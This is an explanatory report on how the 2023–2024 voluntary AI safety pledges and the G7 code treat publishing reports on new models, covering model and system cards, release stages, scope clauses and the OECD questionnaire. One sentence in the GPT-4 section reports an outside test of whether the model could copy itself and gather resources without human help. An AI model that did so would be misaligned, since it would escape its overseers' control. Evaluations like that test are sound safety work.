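# What the 2023–2024 voluntary AI safety pledges say about publishing reports on new models

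## Model reports and voluntary pledges before July 2023

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a document with each new model that describes what it can do, where it fails and how they tested it for safety. Researchers started this practice, and until mid-2023 each company decided for itself whether to follow it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the leading developers publicly promised to do so by accepting three voluntary texts that governments wrote or negotiated: the White House commitments, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Disputes over whether a company has kept its promise tend to be about what kind of document is enough, when a model counts as released, and what the company actually promised.

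Here, a transparency report is any public document on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, whatever the company calls it. The name comes from social media. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 2010, when Google started to publish how often governments asked it to remove content or hand over information. Those older reports come out at regular intervals and cover a whole platform. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that AI reports also come out at regular intervals, but AI developers already tended to write about one model at a time, mostly in documents called "model cards", "system cards" and "technical reports".

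### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model, its intended uses, its limits and its test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019, so many people date it to 2019. They were responding to a series of failures that came to light only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers of these systems had little documentation that could have warned them.

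Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages. It has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might change its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important section is the quantitative results, which a developer would break down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, so that readers could see if a model with a good average did badly for some people. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

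Two features of the proposal matter for what came later. The card was to accompany the model, which implies releasing them together, and companies had considerable discretion over what to disclose. The proposal acknowledged that information on training data might not be possible to provide in practice, and said that the model details were no "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques". Google still uses model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a running list with entries up to November 2026, defines them as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated".

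A system card covers a whole product rather than a single model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that people rarely use a model on its own. They use products that combine one or more models with filters, usage rules and human reviewers, and the same model can behave differently in different products. For example, an image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, and a model card for the classifier would not describe either system. Meta also introduced a pilot system card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed.

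Meta wanted a system card that ordinary users could understand. OpenAI adopted the name for a longer document that reports tests for dangerous behaviour and the safeguards the company added in response. It used the name before GPT-4. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to a file named "system card" for the preview of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later adopted the same term.

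A technical report describes a model or a family of models in the format and at the length of a research paper. It typically covers the training method and scores on standard tests, and sometimes includes safety results. A company may publish it after the model card, occasionally well after, so it can be hard to give a single date on which the company reported on the model. None of the three names has a fixed legal or scientific meaning, so a reader has to check what a document contains before treating it as a transparency report.

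### What OpenAI published with GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows what a leading developer thought was enough to publish about a new model four months before the first pledge. OpenAI released the report with the model in March 2023 and included a system card in the same file.

The technical report itself is mostly about capability. OpenAI gave GPT-4's results on many human exams, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the 90th percentile, up from around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI also explained how it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and warned that GPT-4 still made up facts and reasoned incorrectly at times. It declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, how it built the training data, or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications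 of large-scale models like GPT-4".

The system card contains the safety evidence. OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk, from false statements and privacy to cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. More than 50 outside experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it fail or cause harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported that it probably could not yet do so. Throughout, the card compares an early version with few safeguards to the version that went on sale, which shows some of what the safeguards changed.

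By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. When given a standard set of sentence openings, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These comparisons show that GPT-4 improved, but not whether it improved enough.

The company was fairly candid about the card's gaps. It called the card "not comprehensive", said it had picked examples to illustrate particular problems, and noted that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The card was much fuller than a two-page model card, but it excluded image input, a capability the company was announcing at the same time. The technical report presents GPT-4 as taking both images and text.

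Other developers varied widely. In June 2023, about five weeks before the White House announcement, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) graded ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* scored each developer from 0 to 4 on the 12 requirements in the European Union's draft AI law that an outsider could check from public information, for a maximum of 48. Tech Brew (2023) reported scores of 36 for BLOOM (an open model from Hugging Face and its research partners), 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic was one of three developers that scored below a quarter of the maximum.

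Those totals are a rough guide to safety reporting, because they also count disclosure of copyrighted training data and energy use, on which most companies did badly. Bommasani and colleagues found that many developers listed the risks of their models, but relatively few described what they had done about them or how well it had worked. The draft law would have required developers to explain which risks they had left unmitigated and why, and none of the ten did. Bommasani and colleagues also thought disclosure was getting worse, and cited the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 reports, in which the developers openly withheld information about data and computation.

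They thought the standard was within reach. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have scored 42 out of 48, because at least one of the two companies was already doing nearly everything on the list.

### When a model counts as released

A model can have users for months before the public hears of it. Companies use their own labels for the steps along the way, but the usual path has four stages:

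- Internal use. Only the developer's staff run the model, to test it or to help with their own work.
- Limited testing. The developer lets in selected outsiders, such as red-teamers or a few trusted customers.
- Preview or experimental release. Outside users can try the model under a label saying that it is not final. The group may be small, or it may be anyone with an account.
- General availability. The company calls the model final and offers it to all its customers.

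OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers that month, though few people would call that testing a release. The company put the model on sale in March 2023, about seven months later.

DALL·E 2 is a harder case because any of several dates could count as its release. OpenAI opened it to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. By 18 May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), those users had made more than 3 million images, and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Access through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their products, came seven months after the first opening. OpenAI wrote about risk before API access began, summarising "initial findings on potential risks" during the preview in a text excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms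 from AI.

Some models never reach general availability. According to a footnote to Google DeepMind's list of model cards, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only in experimental form. The list has no card for it. If a duty to report starts at general availability, it never applies to such a model, however many people use it. If the duty starts at the first preview, the company must have its report ready while it is still changing the model. Companies have reasons to favour the later date, since test results on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. The public has a reason to favour the earlier one, because people start to rely on the model, and others start trying to misuse it, at the first preview.

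No outside standard settled the matter in 2023. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) surveyed five years of releases and sorted them by kind of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable to fully open. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model because it runs on the developer's own servers. Once people have copied a downloadable model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer no longer controls those copies, so calling the model a "preview" does much less to limit the consequences.

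Developers set their own release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible misuse. Stability AI also planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but lost control of the schedule when the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases and no body with the authority to set one.

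### What a company accepts when it accepts a pledge

A voluntary commitment to a government is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. Governments tend to ask for one when they want something sooner than a legislature can deliver it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the American pledge "an important bridge to government action", and *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that it was meant to address risks immediately, ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress.

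The pledges differ in who wrote them and who accepted them. The Biden administration negotiated the White House commitments with a small group of companies, which it named publicly. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, calls the commitments non-binding.

The governments of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as "voluntary guidance" that organisations "may endorse". The code has no signature page, so a company endorses it by declaring its support, as the start-up Inflection AI did in its post *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

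Britain and South Korea published a list of the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, South Korea's minister described the text as one that companies had established "in collaboration with the governments". A company that has publicly accepted a pledge in any of these ways counts as a signatory, even if it has signed nothing.

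None of the three pledges sets a penalty for breaking it, even for a signatory that publishes nothing, though other laws might apply to a company that breaks a public promise. O'Brien and Miller noted in July 2023 that the White House commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges.

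Supporters of the Seoul commitments had more modest expectations. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who also welcomed the commitments, said that regulation would obviously have to follow. Public judgement puts real pressure on companies that sell to cautious customers and deal with governments, but only if the promises are clear enough for outsiders to tell when a company has broken them.

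The three texts, with the number of companies behind each:

- 21 July 2023: the White House commitments. Seven companies accepted them at first (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Eight more followed on 12 September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, for a total of 15.
- 30 October 2023: the G7 code of conduct, by the date in the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). It has no official list of signatories. The nearest thing to a count is the number of companies that have filed reports on how they apply it, which was 19 in the first round of April 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that collects the reports, listed 60 by 19 November 2026, with several organisations appearing twice.
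- 21 May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed at the outset, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, which brought the total to 20.

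## The White House commitments of July and September 2023

Seven companies accepted the original White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more accepted a revised version in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Both versions have eight numbered commitments under the same headings, and the wording of commitment 6, the promise to report on models, is identical in both. The main change was to the scope clause, a sentence near the top that limits which models the commitments cover and can therefore determine whether the promise to report applies at all.

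The White House also issued a fact sheet with each version of the commitments, and the fact sheets are shorter and less precise. The September fact sheet describes a promise to report on "their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" but omits the scope clause, so the companies appear to have promised more than they did. When the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they were meeting the commitments, Inflection, one of the signatories, answered point by point using the fact sheet's wording.

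### What a report should include

Commitment 6 consists of a heading and three sentences. In the heading, as it appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the July document, companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promise to discuss societal risks, such as "effects on fairness and bias". The sentences below the heading give a reason, a promise and a list. The reason is that people who use or interact with AI systems "should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of those systems. The promise is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The list has four things that the reports "should include":

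- The safety evaluations that the company carried out. These include tests for dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".
- Any "significant limitations in performance" that affect what people can appropriately use the model for.
- A discussion of how the model affects "societal risks such as fairness and bias".
- The results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, that the company did "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

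Companies "commit" to publish reports, but the reports only "should" contain the four items. A company that published a report with nothing about bias would have met its commitment to publish but omitted something the report should contain.

The list also omits what the model can do and what people should not use it for, both of which are in the heading. Anyone checking a report therefore has to combine the heading and the list. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, where they scored the signatories on seven yes-or-no items for commitment 6.

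The limit on reporting dangerous capabilities exists because a detailed account of how far a model can help someone make a pathogen might itself help someone make one. But each company judges for itself what is "responsible" to publish, and it does not have to tell readers that it held something back. If a report has no results on biology, a reader can't tell whether the company skipped the tests or ran them and thought the results too risky to publish.

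Commitment 6 has no similar exception for trade secrets, but companies hardly need one because the commitment does not cover a model's size, hardware, training data or training method, all of which OpenAI had declined to disclose about GPT-4. The commitment was close to existing practice, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, published in Fortune four days after the announcement. For the most part, the leading developers were already publishing what their systems could and could not do.

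In commitment 1, on red-teaming, the companies also agreed to disclose "their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports", with a bracketed reference to commitment 6. The phrase "transparency reports" appears nowhere else in the document, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, uses it for the reports under commitment 6. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) lists transparency reports and red-teaming among the practices that the commitments promote.

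Commitment 1 is about procedures and commitment 6 is about results, so a complete report would explain how the company tested the model as well as what it found. Commitment 1 also lists five areas that deserve "significant attention" in red-teaming:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- the model's use of tools, including control of physical systems
- its ability to copy itself
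- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

A reader of a July signatory's report could fairly expect to find something on each of these, subject to the limit on dangerous results.

### "New", "significant" and "public release"

The White House did not define any of the terms that determine when a company should publish a report. Commitment 6 covers "new significant model public releases", where "new" could describe either the model or the release. If it describes the release, a company that moved a model from preview to general availability might have to publish a report at each step. In commitment 1, companies promise red-teaming for "major public releases of new models", so there the model itself has to be new.

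GPT-4 shows the difficulty. Kahn, citing a New York Times story, noted that in July 2023 OpenAI had opened the model's image analysis only to a small group of visually impaired users, through a partner charity. Paying subscribers could use GPT-4 only for text, partly because OpenAI worried that people would use the image features to recognise faces. Opening those features to every subscriber would give the public a new capability with its own risks, in a model that had been on sale for four months. If "new" describes the model, the commitment would not require OpenAI to publish a report on that release.

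"Significant" is vaguer still. It could refer to how much better the model is than earlier ones, how many people will use it, how dangerous it is, or how important it is to the company's business. A model can be significant in one of these senses but not another. For example, a cheap, fast model with no new abilities may reach far more people than a company's best one. The company decides which models are significant, since the White House set no threshold and gave nobody else that role. Commitment 1 instead uses "major", which is also undefined. If the two words mean different things, a company could have to red-team a model but not report on it, or the reverse.

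"Public release" is a little easier to interpret. A model is not public if only the company's staff, or a few chosen testers under supervision, can use it. A preview that anyone with an account can open is public in the ordinary sense, and the commitments do not exempt models labeled "experimental". Cases in between are harder, such as DALL·E 2 when OpenAI had a waiting list for it. Leaks are also hard to classify. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model reached the internet, allegedly through one of Meta's research partners, so the public had the model although Meta had not publicly released it.

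All eight commitments are vague in this way. In Wang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements. The team names ambiguous wording as a core cause and recommends that future pledges state the specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it.

### Timing without a date

Commitment 6 sets no deadline. Companies promise reports "for" their releases, but not before the release, on the same day, or within some number of weeks. The fact sheets do say that companies commit to security testing of their systems "before their release", but the promise to report, a few lines later, has no such phrase. The argument over whether a late report breaks the pledge depends on three other passages about timing.

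The preamble to the July document contains the passage most favourable to early publication. In it, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to ensure the safety of their products "before introducing them to the public". It explained in the next sentence that this means testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks, and "making the results of those assessments public". Read together, the two sentences include publication among the things a company does before launch. On a looser reading, only the safety work has to come first, and publication is part of the same duty but has no deadline.

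The preamble also has a weaker status than the commitments. It takes up the page before the heading "Voluntary AI Commitments", and the list that companies accepted starts below that heading. OpenAI left the preamble out when it republished the text. The September document has no preamble, so the eight later companies accepted a text without this passage. A critic can fairly cite the passage as the White House's view of what the July companies owed the public, but it is harder to treat it as a promise by Cohere or IBM.

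The stated purpose of commitment 6 is stronger evidence, because it is part of the commitment itself and appears in both versions. If a report is meant to help users understand the system they are using, they need it when they start using it. A report published two months after launch doesn't help people who relied on the model in the first week, though it still helps later users. The passage therefore supports prompt publication but doesn't rule out a delay.

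A test of a model's "fitness for deployment" is useful only before the model is deployed, so by launch day the company should already have the results that commitment 6 requires it to report. It may need time to write them up, but it can't say that it has nothing to report yet. The commitment does not make clear which version of the model the results must describe. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early comment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ee and O'Brien asked whether outside experts would test the model as it stood just before launch or an earlier version that might still change. They also noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to launch.

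Commitment 6 has no deadline, so it is hard to say when a company that plans to publish has failed to meet it. In January 2025, eighteen months after it accepted the commitments, Inflection told the Brennan Center that "we plan to provide regular public reports and technical papers" on its systems.

In a list of extra pledges dated 19 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised an annual report on how the company as a whole manages AI. Microsoft called this a "transparency report", although it is closer to the periodic reports of social media companies than to an account of one model. For highly capable models that it might train itself, Microsoft promised red-teaming by outside experts before release and a summary of the results for "key stakeholders". It set no date for the summary, which the public might never see.

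### Which models the July scope clause covers

Commitment 6 applies only to releases "within scope", which the July clause defines as generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House explained the phrase in brackets as models that surpass "any currently released models". Its examples of released models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for image generation. The list includes no models from the other three July signatories, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft.

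The clause excluded every model that people could use at the time. Kahn pointed out that the pledges therefore did nothing about misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware or misinformation. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warned in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments would also not apply to any new system no more capable than GPT-4. A company could keep releasing models slightly less capable than the best one without having to publish reports on them.

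Fist also thought that narrower systems, without GPT-4's breadth, seemed to fall outside the scope. That is probably right for a model that designs proteins, for example, but image generators are also fairly narrow, and the White House set a separate threshold for them, DALL·E 2. It set none for models that produce only audio or video.

Neither Fist nor the GovAI writers thought the focus on frontier models was a mistake. Ee and O'Brien found it notable that the White House had explicitly targeted these models, which most of its earlier AI announcements had not done. Fist judged that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build them. He thought there were too many makers of narrow systems to get commitments from all the relevant ones.

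The commitments also include no method for deciding which of two models is "overall more powerful". Developers could compare test scores, the computation used in training, or user ratings, but these often rank models differently. A new model may write better code than the market leader but be worse at everything else. The word "overall" suggests that being better in one area is not enough, but the White House did not explain how to weigh one ability against another.

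A larger problem is the word "current", which has two possible meanings:

- On a fixed reading, it means current in July 2023. The bar stays just above GPT-4, and every later model that clears it is in scope.
- On a moving reading, it means current on the day a company launches a model. The bar rises with each new leader, and a model is in scope only if it beats everything already released.

The bracketed list supports the fixed reading. A company that refers to "currently released models" and names them most naturally means the models that exist when it makes the promise. A fixed threshold is also practical, because a developer can tell months ahead whether its next model will exceed it.

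The bar can also be read as moving with the industry. "Industry frontier" normally means whatever is best at the time, and the White House introduced its list with "e.g.", as an illustration. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which could take years. Over that time a fixed bar would come to cover almost every new model, so it would be strange to say that the commitments applied "only" to models beyond the frontier. The wording remains ambiguous because the list in brackets fits a fixed bar better, while the phrase it illustrates, "industry frontier", fits a moving one.

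The choice affects how much the word "significant" matters. If the bar is fixed, even small, cheap models will eventually pass GPT-4, and a company could avoid reporting on a minor one only by arguing that it isn't significant. If the bar moves, the word adds very little, because a model that beats the whole industry is significant by almost any standard. A moving bar also makes one company's duty depend on what its rivals do. If a competitor releases a stronger model on Monday, a company that launches on Tuesday may not have to report on a model that would have required a report on Sunday.

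Reading the commitments as covering only models that beat the best one available at the time makes sense if the worry is new abilities, since a model that trails the leader adds little to what people can already get. This reading makes much less sense if the point is to inform users, which is the purpose given in commitment 6, because people who use the second-best model need to know its limits as much as people who use the best.

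Companies' later statements give only a little guidance. In its reply to the Brennan Center in January 2025, Google cited, under commitment 6, its model cards and technical reports for "our most advanced Generative AI models". Its examples included Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, which is from a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Google apparently counted a report on a smaller model towards the commitment, but it did not say that the commitment had required it to write one, so this is weak evidence for the fixed reading. In its reply, Amazon described red-teaming of its Nova models but did not mention reports on them.

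### The September version

The official September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the company's own best model instead of the industry frontier. A model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The text no longer names specific models.

The White House did not explain the change, either in that text or in the announcement. It probably made the change because few of the eight new companies were competing for the lead in general-purpose models, so most of them would have had nothing to report under the July clause. Under the September clause, Cohere or IBM has committed to publishing a report whenever it releases a significant model that outperforms its own previous best.

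It is unclear whether the September clause covers a company's first model, since there is no earlier model to compare it with. The clause also refers to the best model a company has "produced", whereas the July clause refers to models that companies have "released". If a developer kept its strongest model for internal use and sold a weaker one, the September clause, read literally, would not cover the weaker model, even if it was much better than anything the company had sold before. The White House probably did not intend this.

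The September text also adds qualifications elsewhere. It now includes the statement that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". Companies are to red-team and share information in ways that respect privacy law, regulations and their contracts, and to give attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These additions do not change the wording of commitment 6, but they can shorten a report, because a company that tests for fewer risks has fewer results to publish.

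The commitment barely applies to some of the new signatories. Palantir told the Brennan Center that it does not focus on developing foundation models, which most of the commitments were written for. Under commitment 6, it pointed to its published approach to AI ethics, a statement of general principles. This is not a transparency report, but the commitment does not require one from a company that releases no new model within its scope. Wang and colleagues concluded that pledges of this kind should be written for particular companies or layers of the AI supply chain.

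Unless one of the first seven companies says otherwise, it makes sense to hold them to the July clause, not the September one. The White House announced the September text as a second round of commitments from eight companies, and did not mention any change to what the first seven had accepted. OpenAI's copy has the July clause. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which could suggest that the September clause replaced the July one for the first seven as well. They scored all 16 companies on their flagship models, partly because the September clause is about a company's most advanced model and the July clause names several flagships, but they accept that other models may be in scope.

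It is less clear which version Apple signed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), dated 26 July 2024, says only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments" received from 15 companies the year before, which could mean either version. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called the signing "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products that Apple had announced in June, but did not specify a version either. The September text is the better guess because it was more recent and suits a company that was not leading the field, but neither source confirms it.

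### A worked example

The difference between the versions is easiest to see with a company in the middle of the market. Suppose that everyone agreed on a scale of overall power, and that in the summer of 2023 GPT-4 scored 100 on it, the highest of any model. An imaginary firm's best model scored 70. The firm then launches two more models:

- In 2024 it releases a model that scores 90. The market leader scores 120.
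- In 2025 it releases a model that scores 130. The market leader now scores 160.

Each model beats the firm's previous one and loses to the leader. Assume that both are significant, that both are open to the public, and that the firm has no stronger model that it keeps to itself. Whether it owes a report depends on which version it accepted and how one reads "current", which is as ambiguous in September as it was in July:

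| Version and reading | 2024 model (90) | 2025 model (130) |
|---|---|---|
| July, fixed | No, because it is below 100 | Yes, because it is above 100 |
| July, moving | No, because it is below 120 | No, because it is below 160 |
| September, fixed | Yes, because it is above 70 | Yes, because it is above 70 |
| September, moving | Yes, because it is above 70 | Yes, because it is above 90 |

The September version commits the firm to publishing a report both times. The July version commits it to one report, on the 2025 model, under the fixed reading, and to none under the moving reading.

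The firm might then follow its 2025 model with a smaller, cheaper one that scores 110. Both fixed readings cover this model because it scores above 100 and above 70, unless the firm can argue that the release is not significant. Neither moving reading covers it, because it doesn't beat the leading model or the firm's own best. Companies release many such models, and a great many people use them.

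If the threshold moves as new models are released, the larger companies also have the lighter duty. Cohere, which accepted the September version, would have to publish a report for every significant model more powerful than its own last one, while Google, which accepted the July version, would have to publish one only for a model more powerful than every company's existing models.

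## The G7 code of conduct of October 2023 and what companies reported under it

The G7's code of conduct came out three months after the first White House commitments. The third of its eleven actions covers public reports and is largely a reworking of commitment 6 from the White House document. The G7 governments dropped the comparison with the industry frontier, asked organisations to keep their reports up to date, and replaced "commit" with "should". They also promised to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, which led to a questionnaire. The largest developers' answers are some of the best evidence of when they think a report is due and for which models.

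### What Action 3 covers

In the heading of Action 3, the G7 calls on organisations to report publicly on the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their advanced AI systems. This is almost word for word the heading of commitment 6. The main request comes in the next sentence: organisations should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The G7 then lists what the reports should include, "for example":

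- Details of the evaluations that the organisation carried out for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights.
- What the model or system can do, and any significant limitations that affect its appropriate use.
- A discussion of its effects on safety and society, such as harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
- The results of red-teaming to judge whether it was fit to move "beyond the development stage".

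All four items come from the White House list, but the G7 added capabilities, human rights, security and privacy to them. The G7 also removed the qualification that let companies withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. But it offers the whole list only as examples, so a company that leaves out its results on biological weapons can still meet Action 3 if the rest of its report counts as "meaningful information", a phrase the G7 did not define.

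Every instruction below the heading of Action 3 uses "should", but the G7 used firmer language elsewhere in the code. In Action 1, on testing, organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks, and in Action 8 they commit to research on safety.

The G7 also asks organisations to follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". For reports, this suggests that a company may write less about a model that can do little harm and ought to write more about a dangerous one. That is sensible but hard for outsiders to check, because the report is often the public's main source of information about a model's risks. If a company calls a new model low-risk in a two-page report, readers have very little evidence with which to dispute it.

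The code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models. The G7 named no models for comparison and did not say whether "most advanced" means the single best system or a wider group near the top, so a company with the world's fifth-best model could argue that the code does or does not cover it. Under the July White House text, a company could argue that its model is exempt just because a rival has already released a slightly stronger one, but that argument would be much harder to make under the G7 code.

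Action 3 does not define "significant" either, but its use of "new" is clearer than in commitment 6 because the word describes the release, not the model. If a company adds image analysis to a model already on sale, that is a new release, and the only question is whether it is significant. The G7 also dropped the word "public". It may not have meant to widen the request, but Action 3 has no obvious exemption for previews or for models sold only to businesses.

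Action 3 sets no date for a report, although the G7 wrote in Action 1 that testing should take place "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Since the G7 specified timing for testing, it is harder to argue that it left out a launch-day deadline for reports because the deadline was obvious. Still, two passages in Action 3 favour early publication, as similar ones do in the White House's commitment 6. Under the first, reports should be clear enough for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The second covers red-teaming results on whether the system was ready to leave development, whereas the White House wrote of "fitness for deployment". A model that thousands of people are trying in a preview has arguably left development, so the company should have those results by then.

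The G7 code asks companies to keep their reports "up-to-date", which Commitment 6 does not. Developers often change hosted models after launch, so a report that was accurate in March may be wrong by June. The G7 did not say how soon an update should follow a change. The request weakens one common reason for publishing late, that the results are not final, because a company can publish what it has at launch and revise the report afterwards.

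### What it means to endorse the code

The G7 invited companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse the code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, reports that the G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider Hiroshima framework on 1 December 2023. The ministers were approving their own governments' policy, and their endorsement did not commit any company to anything.

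Few companies have declared their support for the code as clearly as Inflection AI did. For most, the best evidence of support is a report to the OECD, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes as a way to "demonstrate their alignment" with the code's actions. A company that files one can reasonably be treated as a signatory, since it has publicly chosen the code as a standard for its own conduct, but filing is weaker than accepting the White House commitments. On the form, the company confirms that its answers are accurate but does not promise to follow the code. The OECD also warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance.

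By this measure, the best-known developers accepted the code well after October 2023. The OECD's list gives these dates for their first reports:

- 15 April 2025: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- 18 April 2025: Google
- 31 October 2025: Amazon
- 2 October 2026: Cohere

Each company had accepted the code by these dates, and some may have expressed support earlier. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) treated Action 3 as a promise by Google nine days before Google's report appeared.

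Six of the sixteen White House signatories filed a report in 2025: the first five companies above and Salesforce. Meta and Inflection did not, although Inflection had declared its support for the code. The French developer Mistral AI was among the organisations that had promised by May 2026 to file a report, but it was not on the OECD's list in mid-November.

Companies can also support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) without saying anything about their own models. Brookings' study *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes a "Partners Community" of 27 international organisations and private companies that help governments carry out the process and encourage developers to file reports. Joining that group does not amount to agreeing to publish a report on each significant release.

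### The OECD's questions

In the code, the G7 promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" in consultation with the OECD and others. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary from Italy's G7 presidency, says that the G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to find suitable ones. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024. It launched the final version, which it calls a reporting framework, on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

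The Hiroshima process has a timetable for the OECD's questionnaire, but not for reports on models. The OECD invited developers to submit their first responses to the questionnaire by 15 April 2025, according to ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. It also encourages organisations to update their responses annually, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the questionnaire, like the code, is voluntary.

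The form has seven sections, and the third is about transparency reporting. In question 3.a of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, an organisation says whether it publishes clear reports or technical documentation on what its systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses. There are three follow-up questions:

- 3.a.i: "How often are such reports usually updated?"
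- 3.a.ii: "How are new significant releases reflected in such reports?"
- 3.a.iii: Which of a list of contents does the public documentation include? The list closely follows the four examples in Action 3.

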